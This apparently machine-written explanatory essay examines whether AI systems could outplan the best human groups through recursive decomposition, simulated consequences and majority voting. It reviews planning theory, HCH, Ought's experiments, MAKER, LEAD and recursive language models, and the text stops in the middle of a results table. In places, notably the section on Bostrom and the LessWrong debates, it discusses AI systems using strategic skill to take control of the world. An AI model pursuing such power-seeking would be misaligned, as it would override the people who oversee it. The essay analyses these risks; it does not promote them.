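# Superhuman strategic planning through recursive decomposition and simulated consequences

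## What would count as superhuman strategic planning?

Strategic planning means choosing a course of action over a long period, under uncertainty, while other actors respond. Company boards do it when they decide which markets to enter, general staffs when they plan a campaign, and governments when they design a tax that people will try to avoid. One forecast about artificial intelligence is that machines will do this better than the best human groups. Such a system would split a hard problem into smaller ones, search very large amounts of data for anything relevant to each, and simulate the consequences of each option before choosing one. Programs that simulate ahead already beat the best people at chess and Go, where the rules provide an exact simulator, a model that can be run forward step by step any number of times. Nobody has an exact simulator of a market or a war, and the forecast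 depends heavily on how much that matters.

### What separates strategy from other planning

A delivery company planning tomorrow's routes has a hard problem because traffic is uncertain and there are too many possible routes to list. But competitors who see the plan don't make the roads worse, and the manager knows by evening how the routes turned out. A strategist usually has to plan for rivals who respond, and wait longer to learn whether the plan worked.

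*What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) distinguishes strategic decisions by their interdependence with other decisions the organization is making at the same time, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with decisions made at other times. Leiblein, Reuer and colleagues (2022) later used the same test to separate firms' strategic cross-border decisions from those that are merely international. Van den Steen's *A Formal Theory of Strategy* defines a strategy by its function, as the smallest set of choices that optimally guides, or forces, the other choices. It then examines how commitment, irreversibility, uncertainty and the links between decisions affect how strategic a decision is. Building a new factory, for example, ranks high on all four factors, unlike choosing the color of its doors.

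Goals also conflict. A rival wants the same customers as the firm. Inside the firm, the sales director may want market share while the finance director wants the investment back within three years. Calculation can't rank the plans until somebody decides how much of one goal to give up for the other.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, draws a similar line between solving technical problems and "strategic competence", the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when the first actions fail. It notes that the two may overlap. Some recent tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one) cover parts of strategic competence. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents run shops in a marketplace, and one sign of a weak strategy is acting "as though other participants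 were static". *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts more weight on time. An agent runs a simulated start-up for 500 days, and its mistakes show up late, as lost customers and a damaged reputation.

### The planning loop

The proposed planner works as a loop. It starts from a stated goal, splits the problem into parts, gathers data on them, generates options, simulates each one, scores the results, takes the first step of the best plan, observes what happens and revises. Any part that is still too hard goes through the same process, which makes the decomposition recursive.

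Take a firm that makes electric forklifts. It has $200 million and a five-year horizon, and it must decide whether and how to enter a neighboring country where one rival makes 70% of all sales. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The *situation*, which AI research papers call the state, is everything that matters to the decision at a given moment, including the firm's cash, the rival's prices, which customers have contracts and when those run out. An *action* is something the firm can do in that situation. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, such as "open a second plant only if the first sells 3,000 forklifts a year". Unlike a schedule, it specifies responses to events that may never happen. The *value* of a situation is the total payoff the firm can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying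 human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as simulating the future consequences of the possible courses of action, then selecting the one with the highest expected value.

In symbols, the value of a situation s under the best policy is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate payoff of action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next situation s′, and the sum covers every possible next situation. The value of a move is therefore its immediate payoff plus the average value of the situations it could lead to. P includes the effects of the rival's behavior. The formula treats these probabilities as fixed, but a rival that studies the firm and changes its own habits will change them.

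In one pass through the loop, the board first sets a goal that can be scored, the highest expected profit over five years, and gives market share no value in itself. The planner splits the problem into how large demand will be, what a forklift will cost to make and deliver, which customers could switch, and how the rival will respond. It then splits demand into demand from warehouses, ports and factories. These subproblems can't be solved fully independently because they interact, meaning that the best answer to one depends on the answer to another. The cost per forklift depends on how many the firm sells, sales depend on the price, the workable price depends on the rival's response, and the rival's response depends on how big a plant the firm builds.

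The search for data finds customs records, public tenders, the rival's accounts and evidence of how it treated earlier entrants. The rival's true costs and what its directors have privately agreed remain hidden information. Four options look worth simulating: building a factory, buying a small local manufacturer, licensing the design to a local distributor, or staying out.

A rollout is a single simulated run of one option, from today to a chosen depth. The planner cannot run every possible rollout. As Kuperwajs and colleagues note, an agent that makes N decisions in a row with K options each time faces K^N possible sequences. Five possible moves per quarter over twenty quarters gives 5^20, about 95 trillion, and if the rival has five possible replies to each move, the count rises to roughly 9 × 10^27. The same review describes experiments in which people cope by dropping unpromising branches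 early, looking fewer steps ahead and breaking the task into subtasks. A machine also has to limit its search, though it can run far more rollouts.

Suppose that the rollouts boil down to two reactions by the rival. Profits over five years, in millions of dollars, might look like this:

| Option | Rival cuts prices | Rival leaves prices alone | Expected profit if a cut has a 30% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
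| Build a factory | −80 | +120 | +60 |
| Buy a local manufacturer | −10 | +50 | +32 |
| License the design | +5 | +20 | +15.5 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building comes out ahead if the rival is equally likely to cut prices whatever the firm does, which is the assumption behind the last column. But a large new factory is a bigger threat to the rival than a change of owner at a small old one. Raising the estimated chance of a price cut after building from 30% to 60%, while leaving it at 30% after a purchase, would be enough to reduce the expected profit from building to zero and make buying the better choice.

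So the firm buys the local manufacturer. Two quarters later, the rival has not changed its prices but has signed the largest warehouse operators to four-year contracts, a response the simulation did not include. The planner adds this response, runs the simulations again and shifts the sales effort toward ports.

A planner must also choose how far to commit before such news arrives. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), a study of planning with large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots), distinguishes conservative from aggressive reasoning. A conservative planner plans only as far as its verified information allows, while an aggressive one guesses what it cannot observe and plans all the way to the goal. Pouring the foundations of a factory in the first month is aggressive because it rests on a guess about the rival.

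### Better than whom?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one influential answer in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "superpowers" that an AI system might use to take control of the world, including strategizing, the skill of achieving distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition. To have this superpower, a system needs a high level of skill compared with other agents, such as its strategic rivals. Bostrom sets a higher standard for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, where the system must exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, applies that higher standard to all six superpowers.

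In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post from early 2025 on the forum LessWrong, the user benwr proposes a different standard. The post suggests watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Its models of strategic ability are world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. The abilities it lists are accurate prediction of people and groups, social skills such as persuasion, delegation and coalition building, and the ability to plan and acquire resources over years while adjusting as things change. An agent can lack many other abilities, because it can, for example, pay someone to solve a Rubik's cube if it cannot physically do so itself. benwr thinks that existential risk from AI will arrive no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and concedes that "strategically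 superhuman" is about as vague as competing terms.

Both definitions require more than "strategic awareness", a term from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A planner has strategic awareness if its models of the world represent the consequences of gaining and keeping power about as well as people can. Such a planner might still plan worse than a competent management team.

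The most useful comparison for judging the forecast is with the best human groups at the same task, equipped with their usual tools. A lone expert is too easy to beat, since boards and general staffs have analysts, advisers and software, while civilization as a whole is too hard to beat and no one could run the test. Naming the group beforehand also matters, because some of a thousand firms will have excellent records through luck, and anyone who picks "the best" afterwards will be selecting partly for luck.

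In the comments on benwr's post, one reader objected to the clause about tools. If AI makes people better strategists, the reader argued, the bar rises with the technology, and perhaps no system ever crosses it, however powerful. If "superhuman" has its everyday meaning instead, an uncontrolled agent could cross the bar and still be no match for people with AI tools, so humanity would not have lost. benwr replied that a moving bar is acceptable because human strategic capacity changes anyway; crowdfunding, for example, made new kinds of coordination possible. Keeping people ahead in this way might work in principle, but benwr did not put much hope in it, because AI systems could copy most of the methods that help people, with exceptions such as brain–computer interfaces.

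That is a reasonable answer if the question is who will end up holding power, but it leaves a measurement problem. The same AI planner could beat a team that has spreadsheets and lose to a team that has its own copy of the planner. A claim of superhuman planning therefore means little until it specifies the human team, the year, and the tools the team had.

### Good reasoning and the means to act on it

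Another commenter, who wrote *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), imagined a small agent running on a laptop, with little money and no safe goals or enforced limits, and objected that humanity surely would not have lost to it. benwr answered that the definition covers action in a particular setting, not just reasoning. The laptop agent counts only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and an agent sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power. The commenter was still doubtful but agreed that a system with better-than-human strategy and, say, $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

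The exchange conflates the quality of a plan with the means to carry it out, which a test should separate. Decomposition, search and simulation are supposed to improve the plan, but they do not by themselves supply the $200 million, the sales force or the authority to sign a contract. A fair comparison of planning would give the machine and the human team the same money, information and powers, and then compare the outcomes.

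Better plans may also improve results less than one would expect. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* guesses that a 20% improvement in an organization's big-picture strategy might add only 0.5% to its profits, because many organizations succeed through a monopoly position or by getting a long list of details right. The figure is illustrative and not based on data. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued more broadly that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. But part of strategic skill is acquiring resources, so planning skill and power become more closely linked over five years. A forklift maker with a slightly better plan in year one may have noticeably more cash in year three.

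### What the forecast assumes

For the loop to outdo the best human groups, five things have to be true, at least roughly.

The problem must have separable parts, or parts whose interactions the planner can track when it combines the answers. In the forklift case, a planner that settled the size of the plant before considering the rival would have chosen the wrong option.

Superhuman strategic planning needs a usable world model, which is whatever the system uses to predict the results of an action. The model only has to be right about things that change the ranking of the options, such as the rival's temper.

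The relevant data must exist and be accessible. Ten times as many customs records would improve the estimate of demand but would not reveal what the rival's directors have agreed in private. Some outcomes may be unpredictable however much data is available.

The evaluator that scores the plans must be reliable. A planner that compares millions of plans will tend to find those the evaluator overrates, so a scoring error that would do little harm in a choice among four plans can determine the choice among four million. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* suggests several partial checks on strategic ability, including forecasting accuracy, play in strategy games such as Civilization 5, and the internal consistency of arguments.

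Finally, the system needs enough feedback to correct itself. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a forum post otherwise hopeful about training this ability, describes feedback from reality on high-level strategy as sparse or absent, which leaves the training dependent on human judgment. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) says that nobody can check a strategic forecast until long after the choice, and that business simulations test performance against known payoffs when the hard part is real uncertainty. The forklift maker can't rerun its five years with a different plan, as a system can rerun the 500 days of CEO-Bench, so it never learns what the rival would have done about the factory.

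## When does splitting a problem into parts make it easier?

The forecast's first assumption is that strategic problems have separable parts, which can greatly reduce the number of plans to evaluate. Twelve successive decisions with ten options each make 10^12 possible plans, and a computer that scores a million plans a second would need eleven and a half days to evaluate them all. If the decisions fall into four independent stretches of three, so that a choice in one stretch changes neither the options nor the payoffs in another, each stretch has only 1,000 candidate plans. The computer can pick the best plan for each stretch separately, so it needs 4,000 evaluations and finishes in four thousandths of a second. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, a forum post on research strategy, argues for splitting problems because the possibilities then add up across the parts instead of multiplying.

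Splitting saves no work if the best candidate for each stretch depends on the candidates chosen for all the others. The computer then has to check every combination, and there are again 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^12 of them.

Many problems lie in between. The stretches may affect one another only through one shared decision, such as whether to build a small, medium or large plant. The computer can then solve the four stretches separately for each of the three sizes. Or each stretch may affect only the next one, in which case the computer can score every pair of candidates from neighboring stretches, a million pairs at each of the three joins, and use those scores to find the best complete plan.

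| How the four stretches interact | Evaluations needed |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 4,000 |
| Through one shared decision with three settings | 12,000 |
| Each affects only the next | 3,000,000 |
| Each affects all the others | 1,000,000,000,000 |

### Subgoals and abstraction

Planning researchers worked out much of the theory in the 1980s and 1990s. Richard Korf's *Planning as Search* (1987) distinguishes independent subgoals, which a planner can pursue without regard to the rest, from serializable ones, which it can reach one after another without undoing earlier ones. Some problems have no obvious subgoals of either kind. For example, after solving one face of a Rubik's Cube, a person generally has to break it up, at least for a few moves, to solve the next.

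Korf also analyzed abstraction, which means making a coarse plan first and filling in the details later. With a suitable hierarchy of levels, the search time grows with the logarithm of the number of possible situations instead of with the number itself. (The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40.) Craig Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) gives conditions under which abstraction makes the search grow in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially. One demanding condition is that the planner must never have to abandon a coarse plan because the details won't work.

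People depend on abstraction all the time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that a lifetime involves about 20 trillion actions, based on 100 years of sending ten commands a second to each of 640 muscles (Russell, in *Life*, a conference talk). A trip to a conference takes around 3 billion of these actions, but nobody plans it muscle by muscle. The traveler decides to fly from San Francisco, then to take the train to the airport, then how to walk to the station.

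Splitting a problem into parts makes it easier if every coarse plan that looks successful has a detailed version that succeeds, which planning researchers call the downward refinement property. Russell writes that Bacchus and Yang argued in 1991 that it was naive to expect this property in general. His group later proved that it always holds if the planner's claims about its high-level actions are true. Making true claims is difficult because an action's effects can depend on how it is carried out. For example, "go to the airport" certainly puts the traveler at the airport, but it may or may not leave a car there.

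If each high-level action has an upper and a lower bound on what it can reach, a planner can sometimes prove that a coarse plan will work, or can't work, before filling in the details. On a simulated warehouse problem that needed a 90-step plan, planners without these bounds had not finished after 10,000 seconds. But the method assumes that the planner controls how each high-level action turns out. That assumption fails for an action like "enter the neighboring country", because a rival decides part of the outcome.

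### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts are roughly independent in the short run and depend on each other only in aggregate in the long run. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Over an hour, the rooms barely affect each other, and over a day, they affect each other only through their average temperatures. A planner can work on the parts of such a system separately and pass summaries between them.

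Some of the forklift maker's problem is like this. Once the board has settled on a price and a plant size, the planner can estimate demand from ports and from factories separately. It can also plan spare-parts deliveries, mechanics' training and safety approvals almost independently.

The $200 million budget links all the parts, but loosely. The planner can charge each part interest on the money it uses and raise the rate until total spending fits the budget. Each part can then be planned using only the rate, without the plans for the others. This works well for spending that can be adjusted by small amounts, such as advertising, but badly for a factory, which is useless if only half of it is built.

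Price, sales, cost per forklift, plant size and the rival's response can't be worked out separately, because they depend on each other. The planner can still split up most of the other work by fixing the plant size and price first, which with three plant sizes and five prices means working through fifteen cases. The rival's response is harder to handle because the firm can't set it.

The links between subproblems can also change. In the first month, the planner reasonably treated demand from warehouses as a separate subproblem that depended mainly on price. By the third quarter, that split was wrong because the rival's four-year contracts had made demand depend on the rival too.

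### How hard is planning in the worst case?

No known way of splitting problems makes every planning problem easy. Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) studies a simple kind of planning in which a situation is a list of facts, each true or false, and an action changes some of them when certain others hold. The paper proves that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

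One source of the difficulty is the number of possible situations. Thirty true-or-false facts allow more than a billion, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. This kind of planning also leaves out strategy, since the effect of every action is certain, the planner sees everything, and nobody is working against it.

Still, a worst-case proof is weak evidence about typical problems. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* defines a problem's width as roughly the number of facts a planner has to track together. The paper's search procedure takes time exponential in the width, but it quickly solves problems with single-fact goals in many standard test domains, because their width is small. When a goal has several parts, the procedure achieves them one at a time. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on the problem, and the forecast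 requires that it help with the important strategic problems.

### What recursion saves

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long piece of reasoning may not fit in it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyzes a model that can call a fresh copy of itself. The copy receives only its subtask and returns only its answer, and the system discards the copy's intermediate reasoning. Copies can call further copies, and those waiting for an answer are stored outside the context window.

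Every computable problem provably has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less active context than a model reasoning in one unbroken sequence would need. If the problem fits in a context window of length S, a recursive model can carry out computations of about 2^S steps (strictly, both the window length and the exponent may be fixed multiples of S). A model without recursion can carry out at most about S^2 steps.

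Yang and colleagues show that with a fixed number of levels, the recursive model can do no more than a model that regularly summarizes its own notes. They count several existing systems as limited in this way, including some recursive language models, which call themselves on pieces of a long text. More elaborate systems of agents and tools can't beat the simple recursive model under the same limits, unless the tools themselves supply the extra power.

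The theorem can cover every computable problem because it starts from a program that already solves the problem. Suppose a copy is asked what one memory cell of that program holds at step one trillion. The answer depends on the program's state one step earlier, so the copy can ask the same kind of question about that step, and so on back to the start. Each question contains the original input, a step number and a position in memory, and the number one trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write.

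So the theorem doesn't show how to find the decomposition when nobody has the program, and nobody has a program known to work for entering a foreign market. The proof's decomposition also follows a computer's memory step by step, which is nothing like how a strategist would split up a problem.

It also leaves open how long the work takes. The calls may have to nest exponentially deep, and copies may answer the same question repeatedly unless the system stores answers for reuse. Recursion lets a planner with a small working memory check 10^12 combinations, but it still has to check each one.

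Yang and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false in a way that satisfies a list of logical conditions. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to solve these puzzles by backtracking. The model sets one variable, passes the simpler puzzle to a copy of itself, and tries the opposite value if the copy fails. It scored 98% on easy puzzles and 95% on medium ones, where guessing gives 50%. On hard puzzles, which had more conditions than any in its training, it scored 64%. The best scores from four larger language models were 88% on easy puzzles, 64.8% on medium and 52.9% on hard. But those models had only a prompt, while the recursive one had trained on worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. The 64% also has a margin of error of about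 nine points, because each level had 100 test puzzles.

The Go experiment is a fairer comparison. The team trained three versions of a very small model on the same searches, produced by an exact solver for a 4 × 4 board. One version wrote its reasoning in a single sequence, another erased and summarized as it went, and the third was recursive. The recursive version reproduced the solver's whole search on 91.8% of new positions, against 73.4% for the single-sequence version and 71.0% for the summarizing one. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, it did so 38.5% of the time, against 1.0% for the single-sequence version and 5.6% for the summarizing one. It never had more than 54 tokens (short pieces of text) in view, while the single-sequence version needed up to 16,356.

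That is good evidence that recursion helps a model carry out a long search, although the recursive version still failed on most of the longer searches. Neither experiment tests whether a model can find a good split, because an existing algorithm supplied the split in both.

### A tree of workers

A tree of workers might be able to work out for itself how to split a problem. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) imagined a man called Hugh who owns a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. The result, called HCH for "Humans Consulting HCH", is in effect a tree of workers, each with a short time to think and a small part of the problem in view.

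The conjecture is that such a tree could answer questions far beyond the ability of any of its workers. To prove a theorem, the Hugh at the top might decide that three smaller results would be enough and ask a copy of himself to prove each one. A commenter on the post asked what a tree with ten levels could do if each worker had one day and could ask ten questions. paulfchristiano guessed that it could do roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could refer one another to stored material without copying it out. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

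Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion workers, who together do about 3 million years of work. The commenter was not persuaded, because nobody can become fluent in calculus in one day. The same doubt applies to strategy, since 3 million years of work may not help if understanding the forklift market takes a month and each worker has at most a day.

Practical versions would replace Hugh with a trained system that predicts what he would say. paulfchristiano noted that these versions could not be more capable than the underlying predictor, and did not know whether they would match it.

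### Is finding the split the hard part?

Critics of HCH think that choosing the right split is often the hardest part of a problem, and they point to how companies work. Ten engineers designing an instrument together constantly explain things to one another, so each comes to understand much of the whole. They need that understanding because the easiest way to fix a faulty laser may be to change the software, which someone who knew only about lasers would miss. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would probably fail. Tests by the non-profit Ought, in which people passed programming problems along a chain, gave the critics some support.

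People usually work out what to ask next from the answer to the last question, rather than dividing a problem once and then solving the pieces. For example, the forklift planner may not realize that plant size affects the rival's response until after working out how many forklifts a plant must sell to cover its costs. A worker with one day can revise the split only a few times. She can ask a copy of herself how to divide the problem, but the copy may need to solve much of it before it can answer.

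Defenders of HCH reply that the copies in a tree, unlike the employees of a company, share their aims, so they needn't fight over budgets or credit. The critics answer that small firms full of well-meaning people still coordinate badly, and that honest copies can still pass a persuasive wrong answer up the tree. A better reply is that a company has to teach every new employee its procedures, while every copy in a tree can follow an elaborate procedure that was designed once. Nobody knows how much that would improve on human organizations.

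Both sides accept that some work, such as manufacturing on an assembly line, divides well. They disagree about whether hard problems contain parts that don't divide. This matters because one badly handled part can spoil the whole answer.

The objection is stronger against HCH than against the forecast. HCH limits every worker to a short time and a small context, so it fails when a part is too large for one worker and can't be divided. A strategic planner can give price, plant size and the rival's response to one worker with a large context, and divide only the rest among other workers. The planner has to recognize which parts belong together, but human groups often get this wrong too, and to be superhuman it only has to do this better than the best of them.

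### When should a recursion stop?

The simplest rule is to stop splitting when a worker can answer directly, and to pass down only questions smaller than the one received. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that if each worker passes the question on unchanged, the calls never end and no work gets done. It is obvious what "smaller" means in a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, where each call leaves fewer variables to assign, but not for a question like "how will the rival respond?" That question can lead to others about the rival's finances, its directors and their view of the firm, each at least as hard as the original.

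Many systems stop reasoning at a set limit. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual stopping rules fail. A fixed number of steps is too many for easy questions and may be too few for hard ones. A limit on text controls how much a system reasons, but doesn't account for how useful that reasoning is. A system's own confidence is least reliable on the hardest questions.

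They propose a test based on two operations: expansion (P), which adds new evidence, and consolidation (Q), which resolves conflicts and updates the best answer using what the system already has. If θ is the system's current understanding, the "order-gap" is

Ω = ‖ Q(P(θ)) − P(Q(θ)) ‖

which measures how far apart the results are when the system expands first and when it consolidates first. The forklift planner could read the rival's latest accounts before or after settling its forecast. If the order makes almost no difference over several rounds, more reading probably won't change much either, and the planner can stop.

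A small gap doesn't prove that the answer is right, as Guha and colleagues acknowledge. The gap can also be small because the evidence is narrow, as when a planner reads only customs records.

Russell describes a rule that treats each further computation as an action, to be carried out only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose the forklift planner thinks the chance of a price cut after building a factory is equally likely to be 30% or 60%. Building is worth $60 million in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of $30 million, so buying the local manufacturer, which is worth $32 million, is slightly better. If more analysis could reveal the correct chance, the firm would build if it was 30% and buy if it was 60%, for an average of $46 million. So the analysis is worth up to $14 million, minus the cost of the delay. Another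 month spent studying demand from ports is worth nothing if no plausible result would change the choice.

The difficulty is estimating the value of a computation before doing it. According to Russell, rules that consider only the next computation have been somewhat effective in search and games. He considered it an open question whether a system could learn to manage its own deliberation over long periods. He also suggested planning the near future in detail and leaving the distant future abstract. For the forklift maker, that means planning next quarter's sales visits now and waiting to plan the staffing of a second plant until it knows whether it will need the plant.

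## How well does recursive decomposition work in tests?

The first tests of decomposition used people. From 2018 to 2020 Ought, the non-profit behind the programming relays in the debate over HCH, studied what it called factored cognition, in which many workers each do a small part of a hard thinking task without knowing the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a tree much like HCH, in which each worker has 15 minutes and up to 100 copies of themselves to consult. Ought wanted to learn which problems such a tree could and couldn't solve.

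### Judging an argument one step at a time

In the project's best-documented experiment, people judged arguments about film reviews they had not read. Ought (2020) had an expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a case for the claim as a tree, supporting the claim with a few subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

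People who saw a claim with no evidence guessed correctly in 20 of 51 cases, no better than chance. The method classified 65% of claims correctly with quotations directly under the claim, and 69% with an extra layer of subclaims (a two-layer tree). But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and the same tuning gave 55% accuracy even for claims shown without evidence. Under two other settings, accuracy with two-layer trees was 59% and 55%. With only 49 trees, the difference between one layer and two could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether more decomposition helps.

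Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and many steps were still complicated. At one intermediate setting, nine false claims passed, and Ought blamed the complexity of individual steps for eight of them. Judges also lost context they needed. One false claim said that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations described them as "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered through the text, and no 200-character quotation could convey it.

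Ought's own staff wrote the claims, picked ones that suited a two-layer tree, and built the trees, so the judges did not have to work out how to split the claims. Ought's list of the project's work includes no later experiment of this kind. The newest items, from 2022, are a tutorial and a software library for combining calls to language models.

### How small errors add up

If every step must pass, even good judges can reject many true claims. Ought's two-layer trees had 4.2 steps on average, so judges who were right about 90% of steps, independently, would pass only about 64% of true claims. Errors are far more likely in longer chains. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

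Small steps are cheap to repeat, however. Suppose the system makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least two attempts fail, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With an error rate of 0.0003 per step, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 97%, but over a million steps failure is practically certain.

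Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that keeps sampling answers to a step until one leads all the others by k votes. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the chance of completing s steps without an error is

[ 1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k ]^(−s)

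If each attempt at a step is correct with probability p = 0.99, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 36% chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes slightly more than four attempts per step on average. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

This works only if the steps are small. If each worker makes 1,000 moves in one go, only one attempt in 23,000 will be fully correct. Under the paper's cost formula, the expected cost of the whole task then rises by a factor of more than 10,000.

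The team tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models of 2025, working alone and without tools, usually failed beyond five or six disks. MAKER's puzzle had 20 disks, which take 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move used a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs of faulty reasoning. With a required lead of three votes, it completed the puzzle without error, though one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

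Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish coming up with a plan, which they call insight, from executing it, and they tested only execution. They also acknowledge that anyone could write a program to solve the puzzle. The result therefore shows that a system can complete a million dependent steps when it already has a correct rule for each one. In preliminary work, a more general version of MAKER proposed its own ways to split up a problem and voted on them. The team calls the results on multiplying large numbers promising.

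### Mistakes that voting can't fix

The voting arithmetic assumes that attempts fail independently. This was nearly true for the Towers of Hanoi. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong in both. But if all three copies make the same mistakes, a majority vote is no better than one copy, and the chance of completing 100 steps falls back to 37%. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time, a majority of three will be right only 35% of the time, and adding more votes lowers that further.

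Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, rows of red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers on each side, the solution takes 195 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, each move went to a separate call, and an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. OpenAI's o4-mini completed the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12, and none with 13.

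o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. When it failed, it had usually chosen a correct move but omitted one checker from a long row of identical ones when copying the board. The next call received the incorrect board and no record of earlier calls, so the model could not detect the omission. Different models also had trouble with different moves. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run with 14 checkers a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16.

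Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives a call more context when a move looks difficult. Several isolated calls propose the next move, and the system accepts it if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight-move sequences, some from the current position and some from the one before it. The system then takes a vote on the disputed move based on these sequences. Sequences from the earlier position count only if they reproduce the move already made.

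A model can be much more likely to get a hard move right if it starts earlier in the puzzle. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started just before that move, and almost every time when it started two moves earlier. With 13 checkers a side, LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%, but used almost five times as many tokens as voting alone.

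LEAD still fails if all the isolated calls return the same wrong move. This happened often enough in the longest puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes to 70. GPT-5.2 then succeeded in 80% of runs with 17 checkers a side, using about 44 million tokens per solution.

Strategic problems probably have many steps on which copies of a model make the same mistake. Voting among the copies corrects occasional slips, but it can't produce an answer that none of them proposed. Suppose the forklift planner asks 50 copies how the rival will respond to a new factory, and all of them have learned from the same business histories that established firms cut prices. They will all predict price cuts, and the planner won't anticipate the rival's four-year contracts.

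### When the system has to find the split

Recursive language models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in December 2025, have to decide for themselves how to divide a problem. As Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, explain, the user's text never goes directly into the main model's context window. The process runs as follows:

1. The system stores the text in a programming environment and tells the main model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access parts of it.
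2. The model writes code to inspect the text and divide it, for example by printing a few passages and then cutting it into chapters.
3. The code calls another copy of the model on each piece and stores the answers in the environment. Because these calls can sit inside a loop, a few lines of code can start thousands of them.
4. The main model sees only a short extract of whatever the code prints. It uses this to write more code, and continues until it has stored a final answer.

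With some settings, the copies can also make their own calls. The team tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling its calls. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Text stored outside, no further calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer questions about a large body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 |
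| Label nearly every line of a list and total the results | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries in a list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 76 |

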